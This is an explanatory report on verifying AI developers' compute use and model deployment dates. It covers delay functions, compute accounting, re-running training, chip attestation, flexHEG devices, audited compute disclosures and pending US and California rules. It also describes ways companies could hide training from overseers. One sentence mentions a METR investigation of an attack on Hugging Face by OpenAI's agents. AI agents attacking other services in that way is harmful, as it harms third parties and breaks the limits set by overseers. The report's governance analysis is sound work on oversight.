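If an incident report contains the hash of a Bitcoin block from 20 April, staff must have finished the report on or after that date. But they could have discovered the incident on 2 March, so the hash doesn't prevent a company from claiming that it discovered the incident later than it did.

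### Showing that a computation took many steps

A miner with ten times as many machines finds blocks ten times as fast, so proof of work is weak evidence of elapsed time. Some other calculations can't be split among machines, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

Repeated squaring is an example of a calculation that a thousand computers can do no faster than one. Start with 2, square it, divide by 77 and keep the remainder, then do the same to the result. The sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut to calculate the tenth result, 16, without working through the first nine. If 77 is replaced with a number hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find its factors, so everyone who wasn't told them has to do every step.

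In April 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings and was meant to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. By then a rival team with specialised hardware was close to finishing the same calculation in about two months. The correct answer was good evidence that someone had done the squarings, but it did not show how long they had taken.

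An overseer can still work out a minimum time:

shortest time = number of steps ÷ steps per second on the fastest machine.

Computing 80 trillion squarings takes about 62 days at 15 million a second, which is roughly the rival team's speed. The minimum time is only as reliable as the overseer's estimate of the fastest machine's speed, and Rivest's estimate was much too low.

Rivest could check Fabrot's answer quickly because he knew the factors. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (2018), by Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, describes calculations that anyone could check. Such a calculation must take a fixed number of consecutive steps, have only one correct answer for each input, and come with a proof that is quick to verify. A proof of sequential work is similar but can allow more than one valid answer.

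These methods work well together. Suppose a company takes a random number published on 1 June, feeds it into a delay function that needs at least 30 days, and publishes the hash of the answer on 10 July. The company must have learned the answer between 1 and 10 July. But this doesn't show what its other computers were doing in June, because the delay function proves only that someone carried out its steps, and training a model consists of different steps.

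### Why a maximum is harder to prove

Delay functions and proofs of work show that someone did at least a certain amount of computation, but enforcing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP means checking whether a company did more than it reported. A company can produce the result of a computation as evidence that it did the work, but it has no such result to prove that a computation never happened. Even a perfect record of one training run can't show whether the company left out another.

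*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the overseer's work into two tasks. The overseer has to check that a company's declared uses of chips are accurate and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. The system is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a company that wants to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely.

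One way to show that chips didn't do something is to show that they were busy doing something else. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The overseer verifies as much of the chips' time as possible and calculates the most that they could have done in the rest:

largest undeclared computation = chips × peak speed × time × share of chip time not verified.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In 90 days they could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the overseer verifies 90 per cent of their time, the chips could have done at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the remaining 10 per cent, which is too little for a secret training run above the EU's threshold. With 100,000 chips, the unverified 10 per cent would allow 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the overseer would have to verify nearly 99 per cent to rule out such a run. Accounting therefore has to be more precise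 for companies with more chips.

Declared compute is also hard to reconcile with what the chips did because the European Commission lets companies leave out repeated operations. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. An overseer who attributes the whole difference to repeated operations without checking could miss up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work.

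### Re-running part of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the most detailed early plan for checking what chips did. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The company would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the model (checkpoints). An inspector would pick chips at random and ask the company to match each snapshot to a transcript.

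To test a transcript, the inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training the transcript describes and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The inspector need only repeat a few randomly chosen parts. Repeating 2 per cent of a run takes about 2 per cent of the original compute.

A random sample of chips can also be small. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a company's 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 50 has a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part. This assumes that every chip kept its snapshots and that the inspector knows about all 10,000. Shavit therefore also proposed tracking chips from the factory, so that a company couldn't build up a secret stock.

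Later researchers have proposed further tests to detect transcripts that a company invents for training that never happened. One requires each run to start from random numbers that the inspector can regenerate. Otherwise a company could start the declared run from a partly trained model and leave out the compute used to train it. Another test relies on the fact that a model memorizes recent training data slightly better than older data. The inspector can check each checkpoint for this effect on the data listed in the transcript just before it.

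Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well these tests would withstand a determined opponent. The inspector would have to prove that no other history could have produced the same model, which may be impossible. Re-running is much better at exposing a careless or inconsistent transcript than at proving that a convincing one is genuine.

### What a signature establishes

A digital signature is a number that the signer calculates from a record using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact record, provided nobody has stolen the key.

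A valid digital signature doesn't show that the signed record is true. An employee who signs a form listing 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP produces a valid signature even if the true figure is 1.3 × 10²⁵. Hashes have the same limitation. Ethereum's chain of hashes protected F2Pool's false timestamps from alteration just as well as it protected other miners' true ones.

The record is more convincing if someone other than the developer writes it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training service that writes the record. A developer uploads data, a model and settings, and the service runs the training. It records the inputs, the software and the results, hashes the files and signs the whole record. In tests it detected every kind of unauthorised change to the files and barely slowed training.

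The service doesn't let developers run their own code, because that code could interfere with its records. It supports only a few standard tasks, such as sorting images into categories. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and a leading AI company could hardly work under such restrictions. The signature also covers only the training done by the service. If a developer uploads a model already trained for months elsewhere, the record can be correct and still leave out most of the compute used to train it.

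### Chips that sign what they ran

A chip could write the record instead, which would give developers more freedom. It would need secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software, and a private key that its owner can't read. The software could then sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data the chip used and what it produced. Baker and colleagues discuss a stronger version in which the owner can't stop the chip from issuing certificates. A missing certificate would then be evidence that the chip hadn't done the job, so the records could help establish a maximum amount of computation.

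Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which runs an agreed program in isolation so that neither the chip's owner nor the overseer can read the other's data. The chip can hash the model it ran and sign the hash. If an evaluator's test and the public service produce the same hash, both used the same model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

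The overseer can also estimate where a chip is by having a server send it a message and measure how long the signed reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. Answering late can only make the chip seem further away. This works because the overseer controls the clock, though anyone who extracted the chip's private key could send the reply from another device.

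That key is the weak point of secure hardware in general. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. They expect the current and next generations of AI chips to be insecure against a capable attacker, partly because extra security can make a chip slower or delay its release.

### FlexHEG devices

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting the security features next to the AI chip. Their design, flexHEG, seals the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its private key, and it can also be set to destroy the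 AI chip.

The processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. The overseer wouldn't see the exact figure or how the company trained the model. Petrie and colleagues say the processors could also show that nobody had ever used a particular set of them to train a model above a given threshold.

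This comes closer than the other methods to proving a maximum, but only for that set of devices. If the company also has ordinary chips elsewhere, it can have exceeded the threshold even if the statement is true, so the overseer would also need a reliable list of the company's chips.

FlexHEG devices could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run at an agreed limit. Some companies and governments may object to this more than to monitoring, because whoever controls the rules could switch off their chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that control could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree on changes.

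### Watching the chips from outside

An overseer can also monitor chips without relying on anything inside them. Devices called network taps would copy a random sample of the data that chips send one another, and the overseer would check whether it fits the declared work. The most thorough taps would require new connecting hardware. Any tap would be of little use if the data were encrypted and the overseer had no key.

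Power meters and similar sensors reveal less but are simpler. If chips draw more power than their declared work needs, or that work seems unusually slow, they may also be doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues think these sensors suit cases where missing a small share of the compute is acceptable. They are therefore least suitable for the largest companies, which could exceed the EU's threshold with slightly more than 1 per cent of their chips' time.

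Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs use thousands of chips, which must constantly share their changes to the model's parameters. Answering users' questions takes far fewer chips, and groups of chips doing this work hardly need to communicate with each other.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and the update to each one takes up two bytes. A group of chips then has to send 200 gigabytes after every training step. Over a connection limited to one gigabit per second, that takes about 27 minutes per step, or about five years for 100,000 steps. The same connection could carry the text of millions of conversations.

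With such a limit, the connection is too slow for one large training run, whatever the company declares. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know what the chips are doing and only has to inspect the cables and make sure that nobody changes them. But the limit could also block legitimate work with images and video, and it will stop working if developers learn to train large models with much less communication.

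### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to develop and introduce each method.

| Method | What it could show | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip use | What the company says its chips did | High | Less than 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | What employees know | High | Less than 1 year |
| Limited connections between groups of chips | That the chips weren't part of one large training run | High | 1–2 years |
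| Isolated programs on secure chips | Which model and code a chip ran | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Partial re-running | That declared training took place | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG devices | What the sealed chips did and didn't do | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the figures and call their assumptions very optimistic, because they imagine governments as determined as the United States was after 11 September 2001. The estimates date from November 2024, but the estimated time would start only when governments made that kind of effort, so the two years since then are no reason to expect the faster methods to be ready now.

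The methods that are ready soonest rely on people or on the company's own word. Scher and Thiergart write that self-reported results of model evaluations provide "very little confidence" on their own. They don't say this about compute figures, but unverified ones have the same basic weakness, because the overseer sees only what the company chose to report. A register of chip use is useful mainly because it gives inspectors specific claims to test.

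Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could back each other up. Three are technical layers that use network taps, sensors and security features in chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They expect that people will be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

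The human layers could help expose a large secret project because many people would have to keep quiet about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Staff may also notice attempts to defeat the technical checks, such as a change to a chip's design. But a company could restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees, and this becomes easier as AI systems take over more of the work.

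### Secrecy, cost and old chips

Re-running a company's training requires its model, data and code, so companies have good reason to worry about secrecy. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small data centre guarded by both the company and an overseer. The overseer would supply and protect the computers, while the company would control what information left the building. The result could be as short as "compliant" or "not compliant". This is reasonable in principle, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a centre would take one to six years to set up, and a company could lose its most valuable model in a single leak.

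Cost is a stronger objection to some methods than to others. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues. Sensors and some flexHEG devices could be added to existing chips, although an overseer might need millions of them. One sensor per rack of computers would be cheaper but less precise. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware.

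Old chips are harder to monitor. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments might not be able to find. Training runs small enough to fit on untracked chips would escape detection. Shavit argued that old chips matter less as new ones get faster, but training methods are also becoming more efficient, which makes the same old chips more useful.

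Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent training runs of a given size for ever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare for others to catch up. This is a more realistic aim than enforcing a fixed threshold indefinitely.

How much unproven security matters depends on who might cheat. The 2024 and 2025 reports are mostly about states that can spend billions of dollars on deceiving an inspector and have the chips in their own buildings. A regulator checking a company in its own country faces a weaker opponent. It can demand documents, send inspectors and fine the company for refusing, and the company's staff can report what they see. Hardware that a foreign intelligence service could defeat may be good enough for that regulator, especially if the company would need its own engineers to break it. Scher and Thiergart also argue that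 access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code running on the chips doesn't need a flexHEG device to find out what they are doing.

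## Could auditors check a company's compute accounts and deployment dates?

Auditors could probably check how an AI company divides its compute among uses if the company logs every job and the auditors know how many chips it has. They would find it harder to check a claim that a company waited 60 days before using a new model in its own research, because they would have to rule out any earlier use. Both checks would depend mainly on access to records and staff, so auditors could start before secure AI chips are ready.

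The most detailed plan is *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies for it. Under the plan, companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and independent auditors would verify the reports. The aim is to support "pacing", which means delaying when AI systems reach a given level of ability. A company that promises to slow down has to cut back some of the work that improves its models, and its competitors have little reason to believe it has done so unless someone can check. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a conditional version, in which companies would shift resources to other work only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of risk.

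### From chip-hours to published shares

Larsen and Dean describe the accounts in four steps. In the first, the company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. If the job ran an existing model, the entry also names it. Entries for research jobs link to any jobs or AI agents they started, so an auditor can trace a large experiment back to its origin.

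In the second step, the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. If a newer chip counted as 2.5 H100s, 1,000 hours on it would count as 2,500 H100 hours. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because chips were spare or broken.

AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Training a stronger model, experimenting with algorithms and producing training data all count as capabilities work. So does work that improves both capability and safety.

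The third step is to publish the compute shares. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company's shares before and after it moves compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Answers to customers that also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other answers to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
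| Other research, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the share that improves capabilities, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. The company keeps all its chips and uses more of them to earn money.

Each report, perhaps every two weeks, would also explain the company's methods and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that supposedly don't improve capabilities, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that group really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2 per cent of the compute were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 per cent for one report and 91 per cent over four. This works only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its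 description.

In the fourth step, an independent auditor verifies the report. Larsen and Dean also want companies to publish the report in a form that exposes them to penalties if it is false. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would probably check it before publishing, and checking would help find honest errors and any deception by staff.

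*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that accounting rules can discourage responsible risk management. For example, if safety tests counted towards a limit on capabilities work, a company would have a reason to run fewer of them. Counting safety tests and capabilities work separately avoids this, but someone then has to decide which projects belong in each category.

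Deciding what counts as safety research may be the hardest part of the audit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from August 2026, the AI Futures Project predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities. It suggests making companies publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research. A company that did capabilities research under that label would then pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a small share of compute, such as 5 per cent.

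### Why the auditor needs a complete count of chips

An auditor could confirm every entry in a log and still miss work that isn't in it. Lifland, like Baker and colleagues, therefore divides the audit into checking the declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared ones.

An auditor who knows how many chips a company has can calculate the most work that could be missing from its records, as in Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting. A company with 100,000 identical chips can use at most 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the auditor has confirmed entries for 31.2 million, idle time and unrecorded work together can't exceed 2.4 million, or about 7 per cent of the total.

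This limit fails if the company has another 20,000 chips that the auditor doesn't know about, because the accounts for the first 100,000 still balance. Suppose the law capped capabilities work at 15 per cent, a level that Larsen and Dean consider. The company could report 15,000 chips' worth of capabilities work and also use all 20,000 hidden chips for it. The true share would be 35,000 out of 120,000, or about 29 per cent.

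Large amounts of compute are easier to count than most other things an AI company uses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough for the most advanced models. An auditor could compare the company's list of chips with suppliers' invoices and electricity bills, which come from outside the company.

### What an error of 6 per cent would mean

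Larsen and Dean consider their basic method "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even when companies have significant incentives to evade verification.

If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a reported capabilities share of 20 per cent could be 26 per cent. The auditor could still easily tell this company from one that uses 66 per cent. But under a 15 per cent cap, a company could use 21 per cent without the auditor noticing, which is 40 per cent more than the rule allows.

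The same error would be too large for enforcing a threshold on a single model. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, together they reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 48 days. For a company with a million chips, 6 per cent would reach it in about five days. Compute accounts are therefore better suited to showing a company's overall priorities than how much compute went into one model.

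The 6 per cent is an estimate of how well a proposed system would work, not an error rate from actual audits. It depends on the extra measures working as intended and on the auditors knowing about nearly all the company's chips. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". A trial in which a company's own staff tried to mislead the auditors would give a more reliable figure.

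### When a waiting period would start and end

Anthropic's chief executive also wants a law that sets a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would limit how quickly AI systems can help build their successors. Lifland (2026) quotes the main passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under the proposal, a company couldn't use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make that period much longer.

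*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes a proposed waiting period that would start when a company finished training a model and end when the company was free to use it for AI research. Staff would know about both events before anyone outside the company, and the company's logs would normally record them.

The end of training can be ambiguous. Suppose a company finishes pretraining on 1 March and reinforcement learning on 15 April. A 60-day wait would end on 30 April if counted from the end of pretraining, or on 14 June if counted from the end of reinforcement learning. The company would gain 45 days by choosing the earlier date, and either date could be accurate.

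A rule could avoid this problem by counting time from when the agency receives a hash of the finished model, so the company couldn't claim an earlier start. If staff trained the model further, its hash would no longer match the one submitted. But even a trivial update would change the hash, so someone would still have to judge whether the new version was significantly more capable.

Using a model for AI research is also hard to define. An engineer might ask the new model to correct one line of training code, or a safety team might need to test it before anyone else uses it. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. Auditors would have to look at what the model did and decide whether it was helping with AI research.

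The rule could depend on ability instead of dates. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a "freeze", under which companies can't do AI research with any model above a chosen level of ability. A freeze needs no start date, but auditors would have to measure the models' abilities. elifland and romeo think a cap on capabilities compute is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

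### Why checking a delay means checking compute

To verify that a company waited, an auditor has to show that it didn't use the model in its research before the permitted date. Lifland argues that this requires compute accounts, because the auditor must check that none of the company's internal jobs ran the restricted model. The auditor also has to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs and account for all the chips, since the company could otherwise run the model on unmonitored chips.

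The logs in Larsen and Dean's proposal would help because they name the model whenever an internal job runs one. An auditor could find the first research job that used the new model and compare its date with the end of the waiting period. The names matter more here than the total hours, because answering a few researchers' questions takes far less compute than training, and an accounting error of 6 per cent could easily conceal early use.

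Lifland's argument is strongest for a company determined to cheat. If many employees would notice early use and report it, an auditor might need less evidence from the chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with potential whistleblowers, combined with legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies, might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it considers auditors with extensive internal access better.

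Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei adds that a White House accord on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators inside a company could learn when training finished and ask which models researchers were using. They would find it harder to rule out a small secret project, so their work would not replace a complete count of chips.

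Even a small error in the deployment dates could matter. Gould and Bostock estimate that waiting 60 days before using each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that waiting 14 days would delay it by 37. Each day of waiting therefore adds two to three days of delay, so a company that started using every new model two weeks early would shorten the delay by about a month.

Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent evidence. Lifland's estimate is also very uncertain, and it assumes that from January 2027 the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

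Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay, which Lifland puts at six weeks in a response. The training delay would be harder to verify than the 14-day wait. Auditors could use a log to check when a training run started, but only internal plans could confirm that the company had meant to start six weeks earlier.

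### Proposals for California and Washington

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, but it doesn't set up routine audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the lack of routine audits soon after the law passed. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

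In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide by Singer and colleagues on how to carry out the law. They view the law more favourably but also consider it a first step. They want a better capacity to evaluate AI systems, and they want California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

Singer and colleagues say that early decisions about the law, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, will influence for years how California manages AI risks. Detail matters to auditors because they can easily check whether a company logged every training run and kept the logs for three years, as it promised, but a promise to "monitor training carefully" is almost impossible to check.

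ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the federal government check developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would send the government a confidential report every three months on how much of its AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee those systems. It would report important changes within four business days. The reports would focus on measurements that an auditor can check, and officials could order an inspection if something looked wrong. Unlike SB 53, the proposal counts internal use of a model as deployment.

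Officials can use the spending figure to roughly check the compute figure. At $2 per chip-hour, with the same chips as before, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. If a developer reports spending $1 billion on training but no model above 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it may have trained many smaller models, but officials would have good reason to ask whether it did. Spending is harder to misstate than compute because accountants already audit it at many companies.

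*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that an ARI framework would give Washington a closer look at how AI contributes to new models. Senators were working on related measures in September. One would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Another would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so California's law might no longer apply if Congress passed the draft. ARI's proposal would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

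California's legislature has also passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports under SB 53 | In force |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary, work has begun |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | Voluntary commitment to an experiment |
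| Certified verifiers under SB 813 | Bill has passed the legislature |
| Verified compute allocation disclosures | Proposal |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal |
| ARI's federal reports and inspections | Proposal |
| Senate measures on disclosure and unsafe models | Proposals |

Anthropic's published compute shares will come close to a verified disclosure if outside evaluators check them as planned, but Anthropic publishes them voluntarily and could stop.

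### Cost and secrecy

Audits of AI companies can be expensive. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used $400,000 worth of tokens, according to Stan. An audit at that price every two weeks would cost about $10 million a year, which is a heavy burden for a developer that spends $100 million on training but a small one for a company that spends billions. ARI would limit its rules to a handful of large developers. Auditors could also reduce the cost by checking a random sample of jobs. Interviews, which the AI Futures Project suggests, would cost even less.

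Companies also have reason to worry about trade secrets, because a competitor could learn something from a sudden rise in the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities, though much less than from its code. ARI would keep individual reports confidential and publish only combined figures once a year. Larsen and Dean prefer public reports, because competitors can't respond to a slowdown they don't know about. The compute shares published under their proposal would reveal little about a company's methods, and the sampled projects would not include capabilities research.

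The auditor would still have to see the code and data for some secret projects. Customers' privacy also limits access. Some customers' agreements prevent the AI company from keeping their conversations, so Larsen and Dean's logs would leave them out. For these conversations, the auditor would have the chip-hours and the number of tokens but couldn't read what the model did.

### Independence and regulatory capture

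An auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that pays for its work or controls its access. OpenAI paid for the tokens that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents. The investigation therefore depended partly on the company being investigated, though this doesn't make METR's findings wrong.

ARI proposes starting with government inspectors, because it thinks no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet. If one develops, a private verifier chosen by the company would work alongside the government. Later, each company would have two verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chooses and one that the government assigns. The government would always carry out some inspections itself, so it could compare its findings with theirs and easily identify a verifier that consistently found fewer problems. These inspections would cover safety frameworks, but the same arrangement could work for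 compute accounts.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent. Companies know more about their models than the government does, and the same experts often work for both. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they aren't evidence that it favours anyone, but they suggest that a regulator may struggle to find experts with no ties to the industry.

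The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to declare their models safe, and thinks compute limits are harder to influence because they involve numbers. It adds that a government could use risk judgements to punish a company it dislikes, while a compute limit would treat all the leading companies alike. This is a good argument for numerical rules, although companies could still lobby over which projects count as capabilities work.

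ARI would let companies contribute to safety standards, but the regulator would make the final decision and could never lower the level of safety the standards require. Private verifiers could check whether a company follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so companies that had learned to influence the regulator would also have to persuade Congress to keep it.
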